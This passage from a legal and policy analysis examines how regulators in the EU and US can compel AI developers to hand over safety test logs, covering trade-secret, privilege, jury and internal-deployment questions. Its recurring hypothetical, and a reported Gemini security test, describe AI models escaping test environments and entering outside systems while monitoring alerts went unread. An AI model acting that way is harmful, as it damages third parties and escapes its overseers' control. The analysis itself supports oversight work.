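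The Ninth Circuit appeals court disagreed in *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024). It found that the reports weren't advertisements, didn't propose a sale, and would reveal a company's opinions on bitterly disputed political topics. Calling the law a transparency measure didn't persuade the court, which asked, "transparency into what?" It applied strict scrutiny and blocked those provisions, noting that the state could have asked platforms whether they moderated a category of content without making them define the category. The court didn't decide whether California could require more general descriptions of how platforms enforce their rules.

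Eric Goldman, a law professor, agreed with the court that the law was objectionable but disagreed with its reasoning. In a 2024 blog post, *Ninth Circuit Enjoins Much of California’s Mandatory Editorial Transparency Law (AB 587)*, he argued that the real problem was making publishers answer questions about their editorial choices. That argument would be less of an obstacle to a law on safety tests, since a company that tests whether its model can break into a network isn't making an editorial choice.

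### xAI's challenge to California

Another California law, AB 2013, has required AI developers since January 2026 to publish a high-level summary of their training data. Elon Musk's company xAI argued that the law would "eviscerate" trade secrets and force it to share valuable data without compensation, according to Bloomberg Law's *xAI Moves to Block California Law Over AI Training Data Sharing* (2026). xAI also claimed that the law compelled speech.

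On 4 March Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law while the case continued. He applied *Central Hudson* because courts have made only limited use of *Zauderer* outside rules on misleading advertising (order quoted in the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026). *Central Hudson* is a harder test for the state, but xAI still failed. Bernal wrote that it had resorted to "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry (quoted in Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law*, 2026). PTC had lost in Luxembourg for much the same reason. A developer that wants to keep something secret has to tell a judge what it is and how disclosing it would cause harm.

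The ruling doesn't settle whether the law is constitutional. Bernal saw "a distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually win, according to MLex's *xAI loses bid to block California training data disclosure law* (2026), and the company appealed to the Ninth Circuit. In *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, Sokhansanj (2026) considered the case worth following because it previews constitutional arguments. Developers could try the same arguments against laws on safety evidence.

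Neither ruling concerned test results or incident logs. The number of times a model escaped from a test is a fact, so a state should be able to defend a law requiring companies to report it. A company's view on whether the remaining risk is acceptable is closer to opinion. Laws that make developers publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk fall in between, although they are easier to defend if each company can describe its practices in its own words.

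### Why confidential production is easier to defend

A developer that gives logs to a regulator in confidence is handing over records it already has, as companies routinely do when they receive a subpoena, rather than addressing the public. The Ninth Circuit's worry that platforms would face a backlash whatever they reported has little force if the public never reads the records.

Confidential production also weakens the property argument. If only officials with a duty of secrecy read a trade secret, competitors still don't know it, and the developer keeps its advantage. This avoids most of the harm that made publication a possible taking in *Monsanto*.

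But a promise of confidentiality doesn't settle every case. California once required charities to give the attorney general the names of their major donors in confidence. In *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021), the Supreme Court struck the rule down because it burdened donors' freedom of association. The rule applied to tens of thousands of charities, the state rarely used the donor forms to start investigations, and the attorney general's office had mistakenly posted nearly 2,000 confidential forms on its website.

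Safety logs rarely reveal anyone's political associations, but a developer could still argue that the state collects more information than it uses and can't keep secrets. Those objections would be stronger against a rule requiring every developer to file every log than against a demand for the records of one escape.

### Questions that demand a confession

A company may withhold evidence for fear of incriminating itself. EU law gives it only limited protection, under a rule from *Orkem v Commission* (1989). The European Commission was investigating a suspected cartel of plastics makers and sent detailed questions to Orkem, a French chemicals company. The Court of Justice held that the Commission could demand facts and existing documents, even if they helped to prove the company's guilt. But the Commission could not make Orkem admit to an infringement that it had to prove itself, and the court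 annulled the questions that sought such an admission.

The same rule would probably apply to requests under the AI Act, since the court based it on the general rights of the defence. The AI Office could ask when employees opened an alert, but not "Why did you fail to control a serious risk?", because any answer would admit the breach. The company would have to object to the particular question. It could not use the rule to withhold a log, because the log existed before the office asked for it.

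American companies don't have even this protection. The Supreme Court held in *Hale v. Henkel* (1906) that a corporation has no privilege against self-incrimination, and in *Braswell v. United States* (1988) that an employee who keeps company records can't refuse to produce them on the ground that they would incriminate him. The employee can still refuse to testify about his own conduct, so an investigator may obtain a complete log but no testimony from the person who ignored an alert.

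### Safety reviews that pass through lawyers

Legal privilege, which protects confidential communications between lawyers and their clients, is a more serious obstacle. A developer needs frank advice on whether it has broken the law, and it might not ask for it if a regulator could read the reply. In *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981), the Supreme Court extended this protection to what employees tell a company's lawyers in an internal investigation. The privilege doesn't cover the underlying facts, so a company can't make a log privileged by emailing it to a lawyer.

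Legal privilege protects companies less in EU investigations than in American ones. Under *AM&S* (1982) and *Akzo Nobel* (2010), it covers communications with independent lawyers entitled to practise in Europe, but not with a company's in-house lawyers. Strictly applied, the rule would let the Commission read memos that an American regulator could not, whether they came from a developer's own legal department in San Francisco or from an outside American firm.

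After an escape, a developer could have its law firm hire the technical investigators and then claim that their report was part of its legal advice. Capital One tried something similar after a data breach in 2019, when its lawyers hired Mandiant, a security company that already worked for the bank. A federal court ordered Capital One to give the report to customers who were suing it, because the bank would have commissioned a very similar report even without a lawsuit. Capital One had also shared the report with about 50 employees, four regulators and its accountant.

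The ruling lets a court look past the lawyers' involvement, but other companies can also learn from it how to keep damaging findings confidential. They could order one bland report for general use and a franker one for the lawyers, or ask the investigators to deliver their worst findings orally. Legislators can reduce this risk by requiring a detailed factual report after every serious incident, since a company would struggle to claim that a document it was required to write was confidential legal advice.

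### State secrecy

A developer can't normally classify its own logs, but a government can classify the results of tests its own officials ran. The government can also use export controls to stop a developer from sending technical material abroad. Legal privilege can keep a lawyer's advice from regulators and the press, but state secrecy can also cover the underlying facts, and the developer may have no say in that decision.

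In American lawsuits, only the government can claim that evidence must be withheld to protect military secrets. *United States v. Reynolds* (1953) began when a military aircraft crashed while testing secret electronic equipment. The widows of three civilians who died asked for the Air Force's accident report, and the government refused. The Supreme Court held that the head of the department must make a formal claim after personally considering the matter, and that a judge should accept it if there is a reasonable danger of exposing military secrets. The justices upheld the refusal without reading the report.

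The Air Force declassified the report decades later. It described maintenance failures and contained little about the secret equipment. A later court refused to reopen the case, partly because details that seem harmless might have mattered in 1953. Even so, a government with something embarrassing in a safety record has a reason to exaggerate the danger of releasing it, and the obvious protection is to have a judge inspect the record privately.

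An AI developer could also face conflicting demands from two governments. If the United States banned the export of certain logs and the European Commission demanded them, the developer couldn't obey both. The Commission wouldn't have to accept American law as an excuse. It could fine the developer, though it still wouldn't have the logs, and it might reasonably set a lower fine because the developer had no lawful way to comply.

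### How the Commission handles claims of secrecy

Articles 8 and 9 of the European Commission's Regulation 2026/1755 set out how the Commission deals with claims of secrecy once it opens formal proceedings against a developer. The procedure applies to anyone who supplied a document, including the developer, its competitors and the victims of an incident.

1. The Commission can ask the supplier to mark the passages it considers secret and to name the people or companies whose secrets they are.
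2. It can set a deadline for the supplier to justify each claim, document by document. The supplier may also have to provide a non-confidential version with a short description of every redaction.
3. If the supplier doesn't do this, the Commission may treat the information as not confidential.
4. If the Commission rejects a claim, or finds an overriding interest in disclosure, it tells the supplier and waits one week for objections.
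5. If the supplier objects, the Commission can issue a reasoned decision that sets a date for disclosure, at least a week after it notifies the supplier.

These rules put the burden on the supplier, much as the Court of Justice did in *PTC*. A company that stamped every page "confidential" would risk losing its protection at the third step. It could challenge a disclosure decision in the EU courts and ask a judge to suspend the decision. PTC obtained such a suspension while its case was pending.

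The regulation also allows a confidentiality ring, a named group of outside lawyers and experts who may read secret documents under binding terms. After the Commission sends its preliminary findings, the accused developer can see the documents mentioned in the findings, with secrets removed. Its outside lawyers, economists and technical experts can normally read the unredacted file, except for internal documents of the Commission and other authorities. They may not pass anything to their client or use it in another dispute, and the Commission can require them to read some documents at its premises. Any of them who takes a job with the developer or a competitor within three years of the investigation's end must tell the Commission and give up access.

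A ring member who thinks the developer itself needs to see a document has one week to ask for a non-confidential version. In exceptional cases, the Commission can withhold a document even from the ring if disclosure would harm the supplier more than it would help the defence.

The ring exists to let an accused company defend itself. Suppose a hacked organisation gave the Commission records showing that its own security was weak. The developer's outside experts could read those records, but the organisation would have no right to read the developer's logs. Journalists cannot join the ring either.

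The regulation doesn't define an "overriding interest in its disclosure". The preamble mentions only the accused company's right to be heard, so that is the safest reading. The Commission could argue that the phrase also covers an urgent threat to the public, since the article doesn't limit it to the right to be heard. A developer would probably challenge that reading in court.

### The withheld logs

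If the AI Office demanded the logs, the developer couldn't refuse by arguing that they contain trade secrets. It could mark passages as secret, and its strongest claims would be to the text the model generated between commands and the design of the simulated network. It could hardly claim the times at which the monitoring software raised alerts and staff opened them, because a competitor would gain nothing from learning that an alert sat unread for two days.

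The hazard argument would affect where and how officials read the logs. If forty of four thousand pages contained working attack steps, the office could inspect those pages on an isolated computer and collect the rest as usual. One of its specialists would have to check how the pages were divided, because otherwise the developer could put the early alert among the dangerous ones.

A free speech claim would add little to the developer's case in the United States, because the logs already exist and the authority has promised to keep them secret. If lawyers wrote the ten-page summary, their drafts and advice might be privileged, but the logs would not be. The developer's argument that the law doesn't cover an unreleased model is a separate objection, and redacting the logs would not resolve it.

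The newspaper would face a harder dispute over the ten-page summary. Under the test in *PTC*, the developer would have to identify passages and explain the harm that disclosing each one would cause. It would fail that test for the statement that staff stopped the model within an hour, which reveals neither a valuable method nor an attack. But if the Commission was still investigating, it might rely on a general presumption without examining the statement. An American authority would face a different problem, because it had promised secrecy. If the summary contained real trade secrets, publishing them could oblige the government to pay the developer. The authority would do better to remove those passages and release the rest, if the access law allowed it to break its promise.

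## Who decides a disputed refusal, how fast, and at what cost

When a developer calls its logs a trade secret and an authority doubts the claim, the dispute could be decided by the authority itself, a hearing officer who works inside the authority but apart from its investigators, a specialist tribunal, or an ordinary court. Speed matters as much as the choice of adjudicator, because a developer that expects to lose may still refuse if the ruling will come too late to hurt it.

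### Four possible adjudicators

| Adjudicator | Impartiality | Technical competence | Secrecy | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The authority that made the demand | Weak | Good, if it has the staff | Poor, since it must read a document to decide whether it may read it | Days or weeks |
| A hearing officer inside the authority | Fair | Fair, with borrowed experts | Good, since few people see the document | Weeks |
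| A specialist tribunal | Good, if members have no ties to developers | Good | Good, if it has secure premises | Weeks or months |
| An ordinary court | Best | Weak without outside experts | Varies | Months or years |

These are rough judgments, and a badly staffed tribunal could do worse than a good court.

An authority that rules on its own demand, as the European Commission does under the AI Act, has an interest in the outcome. It also can't always check a developer's reasons for refusing. If a developer argues that forty pages of a log are too dangerous for officials to hold, the authority can't check the claim without obtaining those pages. Someone outside the investigation could inspect them privately instead.

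In EU competition cases, a hearing officer handles some disputed refusals under rules that the Commission adopted in 2011. The officer decides whether the Commission may disclose a passage that a company calls a business secret. If a company withholds a document as legally privileged, the officer can read it with the company's consent and recommend a solution. The Commission's regulation on AI proceedings follows nearly the same steps for business secrets, including the one-week wait before disclosure, but it leaves the decision to the Commission and doesn't mention a hearing officer. Adding one would cost little, though developers might still distrust an official who works for the same institution as the investigators.

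A tribunal can be independent of the authority and still have experts among its members. Britain's Competition Appeal Tribunal, which hears appeals against competition regulators' decisions, normally sits in panels of three. A lawyer chairs the panel, and the other members may be economists or accountants. An AI tribunal's panel could include a judge, a security engineer and a specialist in model testing. Recruiting the experts might be hard, because many people with those skills have worked for a developer or hope to. There may also be too few disputes at first to keep a permanent panel busy.

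Ordinary judges have the least to gain from either side winning. They rarely know how a monitoring system works, but the lenient test in *Morton Salt* doesn't require them to. The main drawback of having them decide is that they take a long time to rule.

### *SEC v. Jarkesy* and fines without a jury

An American agency that rules on disputes over its own demands faces a constitutional obstacle once it tries to fine a company for refusing. The Seventh Amendment guarantees a jury in lawsuits like those that common-law courts once heard. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets, imposed a $300,000 penalty on the hedge-fund manager George Jarkesy and his firm after a hearing before the agency's own judge.

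In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court held that defendants have a right to a jury when the SEC seeks civil penalties for securities fraud. The remedy mattered most, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. AT&T* (2026). Civil penalties punish wrongdoing instead of restoring what someone lost, and historically courts with juries imposed such penalties. The close relationship between securities fraud and common-law fraud confirmed the conclusion.

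The Constitution lets agencies, rather than courts, decide some disputes over "public rights", such as those about immigration, patents or tax collection. The Supreme Court refused to extend this exception to securities fraud. The exception might still cover a fine for withholding test logs, because refusing to answer a regulator doesn't closely resemble any common-law claim, and the Court has previously let agencies enforce duties with no common-law equivalent. But the Court also warned judges to apply the exception with care, so a legislature that relied on it would be taking a risk.

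On 4 June 2026, the Supreme Court approved a safer design for agency penalties. According to Mayer Brown's *Supreme Court Upholds FCC’s Authority to Issue Non-Final Forfeiture Orders* (2026), a law firm's summary of the ruling, an agency may assess a penalty without a jury as long as the company has no obligation to pay until a jury has heard the whole case afresh. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) had fined AT&T about $57 million and Verizon about $47 million over their handling of customers' location data. Both companies paid, then argued that they should have had a jury, and lost by eight votes to one.

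The FCC's fine remains constitutional because it has almost no effect on a company in the short run. A company that ignores the fine owes no interest, and the agency can't hold the unpaid order against it in other proceedings. The Justice Department has five years to sue for the money and may decide to use its lawyers on other cases instead. The Congressional Research Service expects that more companies may now decline to pay and wait, although it notes that some will prefer to avoid an expensive trial or damage to their reputation.

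Congress could also let companies choose between the agency's judge and a jury. A developer that wanted delay would presumably choose whichever was slower.

*Jarkesy* limits penalties but not demands for evidence. A judge sitting without a jury can order a company to produce documents. An American agency that wants logs quickly should therefore ask for such an order and pursue any fine separately.

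### Challenging an EU demand before any fine

A developer in the EU may want a court to decide, before any fine, whether it had to answer. Meta obtained such a ruling in a competition case.

The European Commission suspected Facebook (now Meta) of abusing its market power in its use of data and its Marketplace service. Alessi (2026), in *T-451/20*, recounts that the Commission asked for internal documents by category in March 2019 and received only a handful. In November it issued formal decisions requiring Meta to search selected employees' files for specified terms. After months of negotiation, the Commission replaced those decisions in May 2020 with narrower ones that covered three people instead of 58. Refusing to comply could cost Meta €8 million a day.

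Meta sued on 15 July 2020, before any fine was imposed. It argued that the search terms would capture many irrelevant documents, some of them private. The General Court rejected the challenge almost three years later. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the General Court in Case T-451/20* (2023), a demand is lawful if the Commission could reasonably suppose, at the time of the request, that the information might help it determine whether a company had broken the rules.

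The court also examined only the search terms that Meta had specifically challenged in its application and presumed the rest valid. If it had found one term too vague, Meta would still have had to produce the documents matching the other terms. An AI developer could not expect to defeat a demand for 4,000 pages by showing that some of those pages were useless.

Meta appealed on 3 August 2023, according to the Official Journal of the European Union's *Case C-496/23 P* (2024). In February 2026 Athanasios Rantos, an Advocate General who advises the Court of Justice, recommended that it dismiss the appeal. He thought a demand wasn't unlawful just because it covered a large number of documents. The judges were only then starting their deliberations, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Advocate General Rantos proposes the dismissal of the appeals by Meta Platforms* (2026).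 This was almost six years after the disputed decisions.

It is unsettled whether an AI developer can sue as soon as it receives a request for information. EU courts hear challenges only to acts with binding legal effects. In competition cases, the Commission can send a simple request, which a company may ignore, or adopt a decision, which the company can challenge. The same choice exists for AI systems, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. But for models, the European Commission's text of Article 91 refers only to a "request" and doesn't mention a court.

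The Commission could argue that a developer must wait for a fine before it can contest the request. The developer would reply that the request is binding, whatever its title, because developers have a duty to answer and risk a fine if they don't. The developer seems to have the better argument, because EU courts generally give more weight to what an act does than to its form. A demand for access to the model is easier to challenge because the Commission's own regulation calls it a decision.

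Deciding whether a court may hear a case can take years. In July 2021 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together national privacy regulators, issued a binding decision in a dispute about WhatsApp. The General Court ruled in December 2022 that WhatsApp could not challenge it, according to Agence Europe's *EU Court of Justice upholds WhatsApp’s appeal*. The Court of Justice reversed that ruling on 10 February 2026, four and a half years after the Board's decision, and sent the case back so that WhatsApp's challenge could be heard, as reported in MLex's *WhatsApp can appeal data protection board’s decision, top EU court says* (2026).

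A developer would normally have two months plus ten days to sue over a Commission decision. If it waited until it was fined, the Commission might argue that it was too late to contest the demand. Cautious lawyers might therefore sue before the deadline even if they doubted that the court would hear the case. OpenAI and Anthropic answered their requests, and neither is known to have challenged them in court.

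The Commission's five-year limit for imposing a fine is suspended while a Commission decision is before the EU courts, so a developer couldn't make the limit expire by suing.

### Who keeps the logs while an appeal runs

Every system needs a default rule on whether a company must hand over disputed evidence during the months or years before a final ruling. In the EU it normally must, because neither a lawsuit against a Commission decision nor a later appeal automatically suspends the decision. The company can ask a judge for a suspension, but it has to show an arguable case and a risk of serious harm that a later victory couldn't repair.

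In the United States, a company can usually withhold disputed evidence until a trial judge orders production. It must then normally comply during an appeal unless a court grants a stay.

The case for handing over evidence before a dispute is decided is that delay can make the evidence worthless. If a monitoring system has a fault, a regulator needs to know while the developer is still using the system. Early disclosure also removes the incentive to file a weak lawsuit just to delay it. If the authority turns out to be wrong, a court can undo part of the damage. In *Church of Scientology v. United States* (1992), the Supreme Court noted that judges could order the government to return or destroy copies of tapes it had already received.

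The argument for letting a company withhold material until the dispute is decided is that a later ruling cannot undo disclosure. An investigator who has read a log will still know which questions to ask next after returning it, and a leak of a dangerous log would be worse. Gathering the material also costs money. Kluwer Competition Law Blog's *EU General Court rules on protection of private data in competition investigations* (2023) calls it unsurprising that companies push back against demands for huge quantities of electronic data at short notice.

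When a competent authority demands evidence in confidence, the better default seems to be for the developer to hand it over before the dispute is decided, except for the few passages that would do serious damage if they leaked. If the dispute is about publication, it is better to withhold the document until a decision is made, because the first reader can copy it to everyone else. Britain's Freedom of Information Act similarly lets a public authority withhold disputed information while it appeals.

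As a compromise, the developer would deposit a complete encrypted copy of the evidence, with an index, with the tribunal within days, and the authority could read it only if it won. The developer could no longer lose or edit the records during the dispute, and the authority wouldn't have to wait for the developer to collect them after a ruling. However, nobody could learn of a continuing danger from the evidence while it was sealed, so the tribunal would need the power to have its own specialist open it in an emergency.

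The president of the General Court froze the Commission's demand for documents while he considered Meta's request for a suspension. Meta nevertheless handed over almost a million documents in August 2020, according to Alessi. In October the president refused a general suspension. However, he kept the freeze on documents that were unrelated to Meta's business and contained sensitive personal data until the Commission created a special procedure for them.

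Under that procedure, Meta would send those documents on a separate electronic medium, to be stored in a virtual data room. A few members of the Commission's team could read them there with Meta's lawyers present and choose which ones belonged in the file. This protected Meta less than a sealed deposit would have, because investigators saw the documents before anyone had settled the dispute about them. But it let the Commission receive most of the evidence while the lawyers argued about the rest.

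### When refusing pays

A simple model shows why the default rule matters so much. Refusing pays when

v × T > p × F

where v is the monthly value of withholding the evidence, T is the number of months until a ruling takes effect, p is the chance of a fine and F is its size. The left side is what the developer gains by waiting, and the right side is the fine it should expect on average.

Suppose a developer has a yearly turnover of €30 billion. The AI Act caps the fine at 3% of turnover, or €900 million. If the chance of that fine is 20%, the expected fine is €180 million. Suppose also that withholding the logs is worth €50 million a month to the company, perhaps because it can then launch its next model on time.

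- **A ruling that takes effect after six months:** delay is worth €300 million, so refusal pays.
- **A ruling that takes effect after six weeks:** delay is worth €75 million, so it doesn't.

With these figures, the developer breaks even at 3.6 months, or at 7.2 months if the chance of a fine doubles to 40%. Three years of litigation would make refusal worth €1.8 billion, twice the maximum fine.

T measures the wait for a ruling that takes effect, which can be much shorter than the wait for a final judgment. A slow court does little harm to the authority if the developer must hand over the logs within weeks while it sues, but even a large fine may not be enough if the developer can keep them until the last appeal. Requiring disclosure during the lawsuit may therefore do more than raising the maximum fine, and it doesn't punish a company that refused in good faith.

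A daily penalty would also help. Suppose the invented developer faced €8 million a day, as Meta did, on top of the single fine. That comes to about €240 million a month, or €48 million given the 20% chance of having to pay. That expected cost would almost cancel the monthly gain, so the developer would break even only after 90 months. It is doubtful whether the AI Act allows such a penalty.

A developer gains most from withholding evidence when its logs reveal serious negligence, so a fine, like bad publicity, may not sway the companies with the most to hide. The benefit of withholding can also drop suddenly, for example once the developer has released its next model or the press has reported the story.

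The model leaves out reputation and personal liability. Customers such as banks may avoid a developer that hides safety records, which makes refusal more expensive. An executive who might go to prison won't treat that risk as a business expense to weigh against the company's gain.

The model also leaves out interim bans. If the hypothetical developer expected to earn €200 million a month from a new model in Europe, a one-month block on its release would cost more than the expected fine of €180 million. Finally, the model leaves out the fact that the developer and the regulator will deal with each other again. A company that refuses once may face closer scrutiny and a larger fine next time, but it may also fight one demand hard to discourage later ones.

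### Court time and model time

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found in 2026 that the median time a model spends in the lead is about seven weeks. The table compares that figure with the length of real disputes, most of them about disclosure.

| Dispute | Approximate length | Number of seven-week leads |
|---|---|---|
| Meta's request for a suspension, until the interim order | 15 weeks | 2 |
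| X's risk assessment, from request to the ombudsman's final decision | 31 months | 19 |
| Meta's documents, from the May 2020 decision to the General Court's ruling | 3 years | 23 |
| Translarna study, from request to the final ruling | 4½ years | 33 |
| WhatsApp, from the board's decision to the ruling that it could sue | 4½ years | 34 |

Transocean's fight over subpoenas also took years. The General Court has remained slow since it ruled on Meta's documents. In November 2023, Meta challenged some of its duties under the Digital Markets Act, an EU law on large online platforms, in a case about which services the law covers. The court ruled on 3 June 2026, The Straits Times reported in *Court rules EU must drop strict curbs on Facebook Marketplace*.

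The comparison exaggerates the problem in some ways. A model that loses the lead may stay in use for a long time, and the log of its escape may reveal weaknesses in safeguards that the developer still relies on. Disputes that reach a final judgment also take longer than the many that settle. But a regulator deciding whether a model is safe to release can't wait for the leading model to change even twice.

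A six-week ruling, as in the invented example, would arrive just within the median lead. Ordinary courts sometimes decide urgent cases that fast, but they can't guarantee it. A tribunal would be more likely to do so if the law set a deadline, limited the written arguments and required the evidence to be on deposit from the start. If the tribunal missed the deadline, the authority should get the evidence in confidence. Otherwise, the developer would gain from making the case complicated.

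### The withheld logs

An ordinary court should decide the developer's argument that the law doesn't cover an unreleased model, because the ruling will affect every other developer. A tribunal with a security specialist would be better suited to the trade-secret and hazard arguments, and it could start on them without waiting for the court.

If the AI Office made the demand today, the developer could sue in Luxembourg and ask for the demand to be suspended. The judge might suspend it for some weeks while considering that request. To extend the suspension, the developer would have to show serious and irreparable harm, which would be difficult for the times when alerts arrived. It would have a better chance of withholding the attack steps for longer. The office could therefore learn about the alert that sat unread for two days well before the court ruled on whether the demand was lawful.

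With a sealed deposit, the tribunal's specialist could check on the first day whether any alert came more than an hour before staff stopped the model. If one did, the tribunal would know that the developer's summary was unreliable, without any of the log being released. It would also have a strong reason to open the rest early.

The newspaper would have to wait for the ten-page summary under either default, because the authority couldn't take it back after publication. If the authority appealed at every stage, the summary might appear years later, when the model was long out of date. The public could still learn from the summary whether the company had told the authority the truth, if the logs had come out too.

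## Unreleased models and evidence a regulator does not know exists

Even a fast tribunal can't rule on a refusal until an authority has requested evidence. In the withheld-logs example, the authority asks because one of the two hacked organisations noticed the intrusion and reported it. If neither had noticed, nobody outside the company would have known there were logs to request.

### The circular problem

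*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) examines laws and bills that might cover internal deployment, meaning a developer's use of a model inside the company, before or without public release. A regulator normally establishes that a law covers an activity, then demands information, checks compliance and enforces the rules. With an internal model, it may never complete the first step. Whether the law applies can depend on how much computing power went into the model, what it can do and what employees use it for. Only the developer has those facts, and the regulator can compel it to reveal them only once the law applies.

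A released model gives officials other sources, since customers complain about it and researchers test it. An internal model produces no such signals.

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would require developers of advanced models to give the Department of Energy their code, training data and model weights on request. But officials would need to know which developers to ask. The bill's sanction is a ban on releasing a model outside the company, so a developer could break the duty for years with a model it did not release.

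Kwon and Casper combine a legal difficulty, uncertainty about whether a statute covers the company, with a practical one, that the regulator may not know the model exists. The legal difficulty is smaller in the United States than they suggest, because *Endicott Johnson* lets an agency with subpoena power obtain documents to find out whether the statute applies. The European Commission could argue for a similar rule under Article 91 of the AI Act, though no court has considered it. The practical difficulty would remain under either rule, because an official who has never heard of a model wouldn't know to request documents about it.

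### Ways to find out

New York's RAISE Act requires a large developer to file a statement with the state before it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model there, and to renew it every two years. Officials can use this register to identify companies, but not their internal models. California has no register, so its officials have to work out which companies SB 53 covers. Officials already know the famous laboratories, so a register would be most useful for finding an obscure company, such as a trading firm that trained a large model for its own use. That company may also be the most likely to overlook the duty to file.

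The quarterly summaries of internal risks that both states require give officials more information, but Kwon and Casper point out that the summaries come without the test data needed to check them. Developers must also review those risks before using a model "extensively" inside the company, but neither statute defines the word. A model can also change a lot between reports. If a developer assesses it in January, then retrains it daily and gives it new tools, it may be much more capable by March, even though no single change seemed worth reporting.

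A compute threshold is more precise. Under Article 52 of the AI Act, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass 10²⁵ training operations, the level at which the act presumes systemic risk. Developers reserve computing power in advance, so they can often notify before training ends. If the duty applies before release, which is disputed, it would largely solve the problem of finding big unreleased models. But training compute doesn't measure how a model is later used. Kwon and Casper suggest that a model should have to comply once the total computing power used to run it passes a limit. That would be harder to evade than a word like "extensively", but it might catch harmless heavy use and miss a dangerous model that ran briefly.

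A whistleblower can tell officials that a model exists and give them grounds for a formal demand. The Commission has launched a tool through which technology workers can report possible violations confidentially, according to Financial Express' *Europe’s stricter AI rules to kick in from August 2*. SB 53 requires large developers to run an anonymous internal reporting channel and give the employee who made a report monthly updates on the investigation. It protects only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents from retaliation. Other employees would have to rely on general labour law. So would any employee in New York, because the RAISE Act has no whistleblower provisions. An employee in San Francisco who used the Commission's tool might struggle to enforce European protections against an American employer.

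A law could instead give the regulator jurisdiction over the company and all its models. Revenue and spending on AI are easier to establish than a secret model's abilities. The FRONTIER Act already uses both to sort developers into classes, although to qualify a developer must also have a model above a compute threshold. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) argues that rules built around a discrete model or system will probably miss risks that arise once AI agents act in the real world, which is another reason to move away from the individual model. But a test based on revenue and spending would exempt a small company with a dangerous model and burden a large one whose AI work was harmless.

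| Remedy | EU AI Act and code of practice | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Register of developers | No, but developers must notify the Commission of large models | No | Yes |
| Regular reports on internal models | Code signatories describe their general procedures; detailed reports come with release | Quarterly summaries | Quarterly summaries |
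| Compute threshold | 10²⁵ operations for presumed systemic risk | 10²⁶ operations | 10²⁶ operations |
| Whistleblower channel | The Commission's tool | Internal channel, with protection for safety staff | None of its own |
| Jurisdiction over the company | Only as the provider of a covered model | Yes, once it trains a model above the threshold | Yes, with a link to New York |

### Whether the AI Act covers a model in testing

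The AI Act applies to companies that place general-purpose models on the EU market, which means supplying them for distribution or use there in the course of business. Article 2(8) exempts "any research, testing or development activity" on a model before it is on the market or in service. Article 3(63) goes further and excludes from the definition of a general-purpose model those used for research, development or prototyping before that point.

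The Commission has given two accounts of when its AI rules apply. In September 2026 it told Tech Policy Press that the duties to assess and reduce a model's systemic risks run "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement" (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*). But the official quoted by Punto Informatico in October said the rules apply only once a model has left the test and affected the EU market, and gave the Hugging Face attack as an example.

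The two statements are hard to reconcile, because under the first a developer has duties before an escape, and under the second its duties seem to begin with the escape. If they do, the law didn't yet apply to the internal research in which, according to Bloomberg's sources, the companies may have failed to assess risk. The Commission could reply that the duties cover the whole development of a model that later goes on sale, and that it just doesn't enforce them during tests. The duties would still not cover a model the company never released.

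The contrary reading is that a model in testing stays exempt even if it escapes, because the developer hasn't supplied it to anyone. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, told Soares that the act is product legislation built around concepts such as placing a product on the market, and that there is no clear consensus on how the AI Office's powers apply to models in testing. He compared the problem with the EU's product liability rules, under which a manufacturer can argue that it lost control of a product against its will.

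The Commission might answer by citing the last sentence of Article 2(8), which excludes testing in real-world conditions from the exemption. But the act defines such testing as a temporary trial of an AI system outside a laboratory or simulation to gather data. This seems to describe a deliberate trial, so an accidental escape from a simulated network probably wouldn't qualify. A developer that intentionally let its test reach the live internet would have a weaker defence. In September Google disclosed that a Gemini model had entered three real companies' systems during a security test, after finding information online and guessing credentials.

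The Commission has a better argument when employees also use the model for their work. *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) relies on recital 97 in the act's preamble, which treats a model as placed on the market when its developer builds it into its own AI system and puts that system into service. The act's definition of putting into service includes a company's own use. The Commission's guidelines also list using a model for internal processes as an example of placing it on the market.

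This argument also has limits. Recital 97 excludes purely internal processes that aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. EU courts use recitals to interpret a law but don't let them override its articles, and the Commission's guidelines don't bind judges. The definition of "putting into service" also refers to use in the Union, so a developer could argue that only its Californian staff used the model.

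Article 2(6) separately exempts models developed and put into service solely for scientific research. Pistillo compares it with EU chemicals law, which distinguishes small-scale scientific work under controlled conditions from research aimed at developing a product. By that analogy, testing a commercial model's hacking ability is product research, so the developer couldn't rely on Article 2(6), though it could still invoke Article 2(8).

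A court would have to decide four questions:

1. Is an unreleased model a general-purpose model at all under Article 3(63)?
2. Does use by the developer's own employees place it on the market, and must that use happen in the EU?
3. Does an escape end the testing exemption when the developer has supplied the model to nobody?
4. If it does, do the developer's duties begin with the escape or cover the earlier testing as well?

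The text seems to favour the developer on the third question, but the Commission has a reasonable case on the second. Developers commonly use models internally before release. OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months, and Pistillo cites a 2026 METR report that put developers' best internal models about two months ahead of public ones on average. But to use this argument, the Commission must know what employees did with the model, and the developer holds those records, so the Commission faces the same circular problem again.

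### What developers could report about internal models

*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) proposes reports in four categories. The reports cover models that do privileged work inside the company, such as AI research, generating training data or maintaining core infrastructure, even if customers can also use them.

| Category | Examples | Risks of disclosure |
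|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | How internal models differ from public ones; scores on AI research tasks; share of internal computing they use | Reveals research strategy or a coming model; may push competitors to accelerate; testing is costly |
| Usage | Tasks; how long models work without human direction; share of changes to the training process that experts review | Reveals valuable working methods; high autonomy may attract criticism |
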